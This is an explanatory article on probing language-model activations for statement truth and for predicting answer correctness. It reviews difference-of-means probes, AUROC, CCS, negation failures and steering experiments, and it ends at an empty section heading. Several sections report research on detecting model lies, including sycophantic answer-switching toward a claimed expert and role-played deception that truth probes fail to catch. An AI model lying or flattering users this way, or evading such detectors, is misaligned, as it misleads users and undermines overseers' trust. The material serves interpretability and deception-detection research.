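# Probing whether a statement is true and predicting whether a language model will answer correctly

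## Probes and the two questions they are asked

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. As it processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations to detect a property of text the model has read or is about to write. Two uses of probes look similar. In one, the model reads a finished statement and the probe classifies it as true or false. In the other, the model reads a question and the probe predicts whether the model's reply will be correct before any of it is written.

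Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, want to determine whether a model believes a given statement, because models sometimes output statements they apparently know are false. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, want to predict which questions a model will get right, so that a system can send each question to a model likely to succeed and spend less on computation. The mathematics is nearly the same in both cases, so it is easy to take evidence for one ability as evidence for the other.

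### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer, the usual design for language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, two components add to the vector at every position. Attention gathers information from that position and the ones before it, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write, it picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

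An activation, also called a hidden state, is the vector at one layer and one token position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A ten-token question therefore produces 320 activations in that model, one per layer at each token position. A probe typically reads only one. Researchers usually choose the layer by fitting a probe at each one and keeping the probe that does best on data reserved for this comparison.

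The position a probe reads from matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the activation at "is" does not depend on "Sydney". *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* points out that only the last position has access to the entire input. A probe meant to judge a whole sentence therefore has to read there or very close by. For the same reason, when a model reads a question and then writes an answer, the activations over the question are the same whether the answer is "Canberra" or "Sydney".

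### The linear probe

The word "probe" comes from work on image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. A probe has its own parameters, which the researcher fits separately, and it never influences the model under study.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general form of a probe. A model turns an input x into an activation f_l(x) at layer l, and the probe g maps that activation to a property z. Researchers train g on inputs already labeled with z. This can be any property, such as a word's part of speech, the truth of a sentence, or whether the model will answer correctly. Researchers normally name a probe after its labels.

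A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector, which is a direction in the space of activations, and the sum measures how far the activation lies along it. One reason to use such a simple classifier is that a more elaborate one might compute the property itself, and its success would then reflect the classifier more than the model. Even a linear probe with 4,096 dimensions can fit any labelling of 4,097 points in general position, including labels from coin tosses, so only its performance on examples outside the training set is informative. Belinkov describes a further check, due to Hewitt and Liang, in which the researcher trains the same probe on randomised labels and subtracts that score from the real one.

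A probe that passes these tests shows that the activation and the property are correlated, but not that the model uses the information to produce its output. Both Belinkov and Ferrando et al. stress this limitation. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to alter the activation and observe how the output changes.

### Difference of means, worked on four points

One way of finding a direction needs no optimisation at all. The researcher averages the activations of the positive class (true statements, say) to get μ₊, averages those of the negative class to get μ₋, and subtracts:

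w = μ₊ − μ₋

Marks and Tegmark use this difference of means for statements, and Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use it for questions. To score an activation h, the latter team takes the midpoint m of the two averages, subtracts it from h, and projects the result on w:

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A positive score means h is closer to the average of the positive class.

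Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and two true statements gave (9, 8) and (1, 4) while two false ones gave (4, 3) and (0, 1). The averages are (5, 6) for the true statements and (2, 2) for the false ones. The difference between the averages is w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and their midpoint is (3.5, 4).

| Label | Activation h | h − m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (9, 8) | (5.5, 4) | 6.5 |
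| True | (1, 4) | (−2.5, 0) | −1.5 |
| False | (4, 3) | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 |
| False | (0, 1) | (−3.5, −3) | −4.5 |

The usual measure of how well such scores separate the classes is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide to the measure in clinical diagnosis, credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that the area is equivalent to an older statistic based on ranks. For example, if two true statements score 6.5 and −1.5 and two false ones score −0.5 and −4.5, there are four pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statement scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

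An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. Values below 0.5 mean that the scores tend to rank false statements above true ones. If w pointed in the opposite direction, the AUROC for the four points would be 0.25. The measure also needs no cut-off. Adding 10 to every score in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.75, although a rule that calls everything above zero true would now accept all four statements. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say they use AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold. This is useful when a researcher trains a probe on one dataset and tests it on another without retraining, since the new scores may be in the right order but too high or too low. A deployed probe does need a cut-off, however, and AUROC does not provide one.

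Weights of (−1, 2) separate these statements better than difference of means did, giving both true statements exactly 7 and both false ones exactly 2. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier, would find that direction. Marks and Tegmark argue that the better separation can be misleading. Suppose the model represents truth along (3, 4) and some unrelated feature, perhaps sentence length, along (2, 1). Within each class, the two invented activations differ only along (2, 1). Logistic regression removes that variation by choosing a direction at right angles to the unrelated feature, which is far from the truth direction (3, 4). Difference of means returns (3, 4) because the unrelated feature averages out.

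The vector w contains everything that differs on average between the true and false statements, whatever the researcher meant the labels to capture. If the true statements were longer on average, w would point partly towards length, and the probe would score long sentences as truer.

### Truth probes, answer probes and predictive probes

The capital of Australia is Canberra, and Sydney is a common wrong answer. This example can illustrate all the kinds of probe for truth and correctness.

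A truth probe classifies a complete statement supplied to the model, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", as true or false. Marks and Tegmark use "truth" only for declarative factual statements. They explicitly exclude correct question answering, so "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value in their sense. For most of their analysis, they read the activation at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence.

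An answer probe takes a question and the answer the model has just written, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Sydney", and classifies the answer as correct or incorrect. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) uses the activation at the final token of the answer, which for a mathematical problem is the last token of the number.

A predictive probe estimates whether a model will correctly answer a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?", using only activations from before the model outputs its first token. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use the activation at the last token of the question. Chat models wrap the user's words in marker tokens, the last of which opens the assistant's turn. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes can use the activation at any of several positions among the marker tokens after the question.

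| | Truth probe | Answer probe | Predictive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text read | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | "What is the capital of Australia?" followed by "Sydney" | "What is the capital of Australia?" |
| Token position | End of the statement | End of the answer | End of the prompt, before any output |
| Who wrote the claim | A researcher or other outside source | The model | Nobody; there is no claim yet |
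| What the label belongs to | The statement, for every model alike | The answer that this model wrote | The question, the model and the way of decoding |

Some experiments fit partly in both columns. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs every question with one correct and one incorrect answer. The incorrect answer comes from the model's own generations if it has produced an incorrect one, and otherwise from the remaining multiple-choice options. In such a mixture, if the correct answers came from an answer key and the incorrect ones from the model, a probe could separate them by style rather than correctness.

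Truth and correctness differ most in the last row of the table. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false whichever model is used, and a researcher can label it with an atlas. But to label the question "What is the capital of Australia?" for a predictive probe, the researcher has to run the model and grade its answer. If one model answers "Canberra" and another "Sydney", the question is labeled "correct" for the first and "incorrect" for the second, and a newer version of either model may reverse its label. A predictive probe therefore has to learn something about the particular model, or at least about how models of its kind tend to perform.

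The label can also change while the model stays the same. A model does not contain one answer to a question; it assigns probabilities to many. Imagine that after "What is the capital of Australia?" a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5, "Canberra" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.2, and that each answer is a single token. Greedy decoding always chooses the likeliest next token, so the model answers "Sydney" every time and the label is "incorrect". If the model instead samples from its probabilities, it is right 30 percent of the time. That share is its success rate on the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimate it by drawing a number of answers, K, and counting the correct ones:

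estimated success rate = (number of correct answers among the K samples) / K

They also consider two ways of turning several samples into a single yes or no. Under majority voting, the most frequent answer counts as the model's answer, and here that will usually be "Sydney". Under pass@K, one correct answer among the K samples is enough. With five samples, the chance of at least one "Canberra" is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, so a question that the model always fails under greedy decoding would probably count as a success. The activation at the end of the question is the same in all of these cases, so a predictive probe gives the question one score regardless of the samples and cannot pick out which sampled answers will be right.

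### Why neither ability implies the other

Many people know that Sydney is not the capital of Australia but could not name the city that is. A model in the same position would have activations that mark "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false, yet it would still answer "What is the capital of Australia?" incorrectly. Answering takes more information than rejecting a claim, because the model has to pick out the right answer from all the candidates, not just rule out one, and then produce it as text. High accuracy from a truth probe therefore does not show that the model will answer the matching questions correctly, let alone that its activations over those questions predict whether it will.

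A model can answer a question correctly without having a truth signal. When asked for the capital of Australia, it may write "Canberra" because that is the most likely next token, even if no direction in its activations separates true sentences about capitals from false ones.

Predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly does not help distinguish true statements from false ones. Suppose a researcher writes one true and one false statement for each of a thousand questions, and gives both statements the predictive probe's score for the question they share. The true and false statements then have identical sets of scores, so the AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5, however good the scores are as forecasts. For example, a low score for "What is the capital of Australia?" means that the model will probably get it wrong, but "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" both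 receive that same score.

The forecast is evidence about only one claim, the one the model is about to write. If the model has been right on nine out of ten questions with similar scores, its next answer is probably correct. But this inference rests on the model's record on such questions, not on the content of the answer, so changing "Canberra" to "Sydney" afterward would not change the forecast.

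A probe could predict well whether a model will answer correctly even if the model's activations contain no information about the right answer. Models answer questions about obscure villages incorrectly more often than questions about national capitals, so a probe that detects only how obscure the subject is would still rank many questions reasonably well by how likely the model is to get them right.

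### Truth, belief, confidence and difficulty

At least four quantities could lie behind a probe's score, and ordinary usage runs them together.

- Truth is the agreement of a statement with the facts, independent of any model.
- A model's belief is what the model treats as true, rightly or wrongly.
- Confidence is the probability that the model places on a particular answer being correct.
- Question difficulty is how often a stated group of answerers, people or models, gets the question wrong.

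Belief is the hardest of these to measure. Lu uses self-judgement as a practical stand-in. After the model has answered, Lu prompts it separately to say, yes or no, whether it believes that answer is correct. The relative probabilities of the two replies also give a measure of confidence. This method does not settle whether a yes amounts to belief in any richer sense.

Truth probes face a version of the same problem. Marks and Tegmark use simple, uncontroversial statements, so the true ones are also the ones that people widely believe. They say that they do not try to distinguish being true from being widely believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a text is rather than what the model believes. Popular misconceptions, for example, are likely but false.

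A measure of difficulty should specify who is answering. Lugoloobi and colleagues treat difficulty as relative to both who attempts the task and what counts as success. One of their measures comes from secondary-school students' exam results and is the same for every model. Another is the model's own success rate, which makes "difficult for this model" nearly the same as "this model will probably fail". A predictive probe that detects only difficulty that is the same for every model has learnt about the questions rather than the model, so it would rank questions the same way for a model that knows Australian geography and for one that does not.

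In most data the four quantities are correlated. A capable model tends to believe true things, to be more confident when it is right, and to fail on questions that others also fail. A difference of means between correct and incorrect cases will therefore reflect all four quantities, and a high AUROC on such data doesn't show how much each contributes. Cases where the quantities diverge are more informative. For example, a model might answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, say yes when asked whether that answer is correct, and assign that yes a probability of 0.95. Its belief and confidence are both high, but the answer is false, so an answer probe that gives it a high score is tracking the model's judgement rather than the truth of the answer.

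## Experiments on true and false statements written by researchers

In experiments on truth probes, researchers write a set of sentences, half true and half false, and feed them to a model one at a time. They record the activation at one layer, usually over the last token, and train a probe to separate the true sentences from the false ones. Then they test the probe on sentences outside the training set. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy because the two classes are the same size.

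A good score is stronger evidence that a probe detects truth when the test sentences differ more from the training sentences. A probe trained on sentences about cities might do well on other sentences about cities by picking up a pattern specific to them. If it also works on sentences about chemical elements, sentences containing "not" and sentences in German, it is more likely to be detecting truth. From 2022 to 2024, researchers mostly argued over such tests, using models that are now old and small. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have looked for the conditions under which truth probes fail.

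### Testing on a topic outside the training data

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a dataset of 6,084 sentences on six topics. For five topics, they started from a table, such as a list of chemical elements and their properties. They used one row to write a true sentence ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), then made it false by substituting a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote the true sentences and their opposites, and two people checked them.

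Their probe was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn. They repeated this for five layers each of OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer.

| Held-out topic | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | LLaMA2-7b, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.3% | 92.2% |
| Inventions | 72.7% | 89.4% |
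| Chemical elements | 62.0% | 69.4% |
| Animals | 60.6% | 77.7% |
| Companies | 81.2% | 86.6% |
| Scientific facts | 68.2% | 82.5% |
| Average | 71.0% | 83.0% |

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results slightly inflates these averages. The other layers averaged 64 to 69 percent for OPT-6.7b and 71 to 81 percent for LLaMA2-7b. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that accuracy varies by topic because the models' training data contained more about cities and companies than about elements and animals. If so, the probe's accuracy partly measures the model's knowledge of each topic.

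Simpler methods did much worse. Showing OPT-6.7b a few labelled statements and then asking it about a new one gave about 54 percent accuracy, as did training the same classifier on the activations of BERT, an older language model. The BERT result suggests that the wording of the sentences was not enough to predict the labels. With randomly shuffled labels, the classifier reached only 62.5 percent on its own training data, against 86.4 percent with the real ones, so it wasn't just memorising.

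Another possibility is that the classifier detects how probable a sentence is. Azaria and Mitchell compared the classifier's scores with sentence probabilities on a handful of examples. OPT-6.7b assigned "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". The second sentence is longer, and every extra word lowers the probability. The classifier scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90.

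### Finding a direction without labels

Azaria and Mitchell needed to know which of their sentences were true. A few months earlier, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had proposed a method that doesn't require this information. They wanted a method that could still work on questions where human evaluators can't tell the right answer.

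Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researcher turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". They only need to know that exactly one statement is true, not which one.

The model then processes both statements. Their activations differ in an obvious way, since one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, written p₊ for the "Yes" statement and p₋ for the "No" statement. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

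consistency = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))²

confidence = min(p₊, p₋)²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On its own, it would accept a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. The confidence penalty rules that out by pushing the smaller number towards zero. Some invented values show how the two work together:

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
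|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The last two rows have the same penalty but opposite answers, so CCS can sort the questions into two groups but cannot identify which group is "Yes". For each test set, Burns and colleagues used the assignment that gave the higher accuracy, so a score could not fall below 50 percent. They also describe a way to choose the assignment without labels, in principle.

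"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense and factual questions. The averages exclude one model, T0, because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, while the models' own answers were right 67.2 percent of the time after an adjustment that made half of them "Yes". Logistic regression trained on the true labels reached 83.7 percent, so CCS missed much of the information that a linear probe could have used.

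Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by putting incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on UnifiedQA. The drop may therefore have come from the unfamiliar format, so the result doesn't establish that the model still represented the correct answers when it answered wrongly.

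CCS may find a feature other than truth, because other features can also fit its penalties. If every question mentioned somebody's opinion about the answer, exactly one statement in each pair would agree with that opinion, and a probe for agreement would score as well as a probe for truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the more general objection that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two statements by subtracting the averages, then assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

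### Statements containing "not"

The best-known objection to these probes concerns negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on sentences containing "not". According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), the classifier failed, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. Azaria and Mitchell's own examples could not have exposed the problem, because they included only two negated sentences, both false. Marks and Tegmark report similar problems with CCS.

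A model that treats "Paris is in France" as true should treat "Paris is not in France" as false. A score that is high for both must be measuring something else, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it to learn what the model believes.

Marks and Tegmark suggest one candidate, which they call close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and a plain sentence that links them is true, while the same sentence with "not" is false. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a sentence followed the same pattern. Its correlation with truth was 0.85 for plain sentences about cities and −0.63 for the negated versions. For Spanish–English translations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

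To test how well plausibility alone could separate true statements from false ones, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 pieces of non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the plain translations, but worse than chance on some datasets where the true sentences are less probable than the false ones. Probes trained on true and false sentences generalised much better, particularly when the training data included each kind of statement and its opposite. In the larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts classified over 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly, even though the two sets of sentences share no obvious superficial feature.

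That left open whether models have one direction for truth or separate ones for plain and negated sentences. Bürger and colleagues' answer is that two directions are at work at once. They took six topics, wrote plain and negated versions of every sentence, and fitted this equation to the activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B:

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both plain and negated sentences. It separated true sentences from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The vector t_P points from false to true in plain sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

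The equation explains why a probe trained only on plain sentences breaks down. In plain sentences, the true average minus the false average is 2(t_G + t_P), so a difference-of-means probe points along t_G + t_P. In negated sentences the same subtraction gives 2(t_G − t_P). How well the probe separates negated sentences depends on the product of the two directions:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

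If t_G is the longer vector, the probe still separates true negated sentences from false ones. If the two vectors are equally long, it cannot separate them, and if t_P is longer, it labels the true ones false and the false ones true.

All three cases occur in the same model, at different depths. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain sentences about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes' AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning that they ranked nearly all false sentences above the true ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the depth that Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each accounted for about a third. In later layers, t_G accounted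 for the larger share, and probes trained on plain sentences worked on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark had found the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the truth directions for plain and negated sentences about cities were opposite at first, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann's objection, since a probe can fail on negation if it uses too early a layer. It may not explain the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found, however. Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers used layers 16 to 32 of older models, where the transition could have come later or not at all.

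Levinstein and Herrmann had concerns besides negation. Marks and Tegmark credit them with the point that such probes may track what is commonly believed rather than what is true. Testing whether a probe tracks truth or the model's own judgement requires cases in which that judgement is wrong, such as those Lu collected.

Bürger and colleagues used their result to build a better classifier. They project each activation onto t_G and onto a direction that separates plain from negated sentences, then fit logistic regression to the two resulting numbers. The table compares the classifier with other methods on topics outside the training data and on role-played conversations.

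| Method | Held-out topics | Role-played replies |
|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues' classifier | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

In the role-plays, the model played characters such as an estate agent selling a house. In one version, the house had a hidden termite problem and the agent badly needed the sale; in the other, the agent had nothing to hide. Bürger sorted the 208 replies by hand and kept 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers. The test was small and had one judge, and the figures for logistic regression and CCS varied by 8 and 12 points between training runs. Still, logistic regression did as well as any other method on new topics but much worse on the role-plays, so success on one kind of new material did not carry over to another.

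### Changing the model's verdict

These results are all correlations. Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses the information by altering its activations and observing how its output changed.

The researchers first looked for where to intervene. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a label, TRUE or FALSE. Then they ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied single activations from that run into the original one. The model's label changed when they copied activations over the name of the city, over the end of the statement, or at the end of the prompt, just before the model wrote the label. The activations over the name presumably identify the city, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the label. The researchers therefore trained their probes on activations over the end of the statement,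 the natural place to look for a representation of truth.

They prefer the difference-of-means probe, which they call a mass-mean probe. When the test data resemble the training data, they also multiply the direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within each class. This correction reduces the weight on directions along which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. In the four-point example of the previous section, it would turn the weights from (3, 4) towards (−1, 2), the direction that separated those points best. For interventions, they use the uncorrected direction.

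The intervention used statements about Spanish words, and most of the probes came from other subjects. For a false statement, Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement, scaled so that the shift would carry the average false statement to the average true one. For a true statement they subtracted it. They then measured how far the model's preference for TRUE over FALSE had moved:

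normalised indirect effect = (preference after the shift − preference for false statements) / (preference for true statements − preference for false statements)

Suppose the model's probability for TRUE minus its probability for FALSE averages 0.6 on true statements and −0.6 on false ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.3. That is a rise of 0.9 out of a gap of 1.2, so the effect is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the shift did not change the average, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. For true statements, the effect measures how far the shift lowers their average toward the original average for false statements.

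| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
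| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from sentences about cities could thus reverse most of LLaMA-2-13B's true-or-false judgments about Spanish vocabulary. In that model, directions found by difference of means had a much larger effect than those found by logistic regression, although the two methods classified statements about equally well. Adding "smaller than" sentences to the "larger than" training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but cut the difference-of-means direction's effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26.

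The last row weakens the claim that the direction represents truth, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text with no facts in it also shifted many of the verdicts. This may be because truth and probability almost coincide on plain Spanish translations, so repeating the intervention on negated statements would be a sharper test. In every prompt, the model also had to judge a supplied claim. The experiment therefore shows that the direction affects such judgements, but not whether it affects the model's answers to open questions.

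### General and specialised truth directions

After Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false sentences about cities, but it did not work on other topics. Some of what a truth probe learns is therefore specific to its training data.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) generalize this observation. They argue that a model has many truth directions, some of which work for every kind of claim, some for a few kinds, and some for only one. A probe trained on one kind of claim finds a mixture of these directions, so it can fail on other kinds even if a general direction exists.

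The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but two further datasets were much harder.

For sycophantic lying, the model first answered a multiple-choice science question. It then got the same question from a user who claimed to be an expert and favoured a particular answer. Ying and colleagues counted the model's second answer as a lie if it switched from its original answer to the user's. The model switched this way 8.5 percent of the time. For what they call expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person. A true statement counted as the lie because the user expected a false one.

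Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both. In the inverted case, where the labels are reversed, a probe that tracked factual truth would have scored close to 0, and one that tracked honesty towards the user close to 1. These probes apparently tracked neither once the model was playing a part. The sycophancy result is harder to interpret because an expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be responding to that evidence rather than lying. However, Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

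When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on every one, including both kinds of lie. This is good evidence that a general direction exists. It doesn't show that the probe would catch a new kind of lie, because the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. Ying and colleagues warn that new forms of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

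They also correct a common argument for separate truths. Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between them, and a value near zero looks like evidence that the probes detect different things. But in this model, probes for definitions and for facts had a cosine near zero even though a probe for definitions scored 0.99 on facts. Activations vary mainly along a small fraction of their 8,192 dimensions, and disagreement between probes in the remaining dimensions lowers the cosine without affecting any classification. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

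similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine.

Training a raw language model to be a chat assistant seems to make it represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes for the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the raw version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

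Finally, they tried to improve a model's answers by adding truth directions to its activations. They used Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions, and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Specialised directions improved the ratio of the two by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction made it about 7 percent worse. The directions made almost no difference on questions where the wrong answer had started out more probable. Marks and Tegmark had been able to reverse whether a model classed a given claim as true or false, but improving a model's answers to questions is evidently much harder.

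### Harder claims, different prompts and different wording

Most of the statements described so far require recalling only one fact. Poulis and colleagues used statements of increasing difficulty. Their factual statements ranged from single facts about cities to claims about how many of five or six listed cities are in a given country. Their arithmetic statements contained one, two or three operations, and the results in the false ones were off by at most 10. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and reported mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

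Probes could detect truth in the early to middle layers for simple facts, but only in later layers for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists. At layer 25, probes trained on simple facts worked on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but not on counting over longer lists. Training on a similar task didn't help much. A probe trained on claims about two listed cities scored 0.57 on claims about five, while a probe trained on five-city claims scored 0.82. Poulis and colleagues think the model checks two-city claims as two separate facts, without counting. In arithmetic, probes trained on statements with two operations scored below 0.65 on statements with three.

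These failures have at least two possible explanations. The model may work out whether a complicated claim is true but represent the result differently. Or it may not work it out in the single pass before the probe reads the activation, without writing down intermediate steps. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' own answers, so they can't tell which explanation is right. They also acknowledge a possible confound, which is that the harder statements are longer.

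The way a prompt introduces a statement also affects truth probes. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without it. They compared the directions using the ordinary cosine, which Ying and colleagues found unreliable, but the probes' performance changed too. Probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers when it was added. When the question was present in both training and testing, probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred to simple facts with an average AUROC of 0.96, far better than without it. Burns and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their method requires a model to be actively evaluating the truth of its input, and asking it to do so seems to help.

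*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on statements that had been reworded or superficially changed in other ways. Probes became less accurate as the statements looked less like the text the models had seen in training. This held across probing methods, model families and datasets, even where a model usually answers such questions correctly in standard tests. Haller and colleagues conclude that models judge truth by superficial resemblance to their training data. They also think this fragile knowledge helps explain why test scores change when questions are rephrased. However, a drop in a probe's accuracy does not by itself establish how models judge truth. As Ying and colleagues argue, there might be a robust direction that training on one form of statement failed to find. This is less likely because the drop appeared with several probing methods,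 but all of them would have learned from similar sentences.

Statements also rarely appear alone in practice, since a user may supply an article or a search result along with the question. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how such passages change truth directions in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they told the model to support it in one prompt and refute it in another. They then subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one to get a truth vector for that statement. They did this with and without a relevant passage, then measured the angle between the two vectors and compared their lengths.

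In early layers, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers, reaching its minimum around layer 15 in the two larger models, but the vectors never coincided. A relevant passage usually made the vector longer, so true and false responses lay further apart. In the final layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the increase was 34 percent for passages that agreed with information already stored in the model. Passages that contradicted this information turned the vector more, by 13 to 22 degrees beyond the effect of random or mismatched text in the same model. For dense legal documents, relevant text often had no more effect than random text.

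For any single statement, the true and false responses come from different instructions, one to support the statement and one to refute it. The vector therefore combines the effects of truth and the instruction, and a passage could change either. Adarsh and colleagues found that moving activations along these vectors reliably reversed the models' outputs, but a vector that encoded only the instruction might do the same.

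### Claims that a model would not have made

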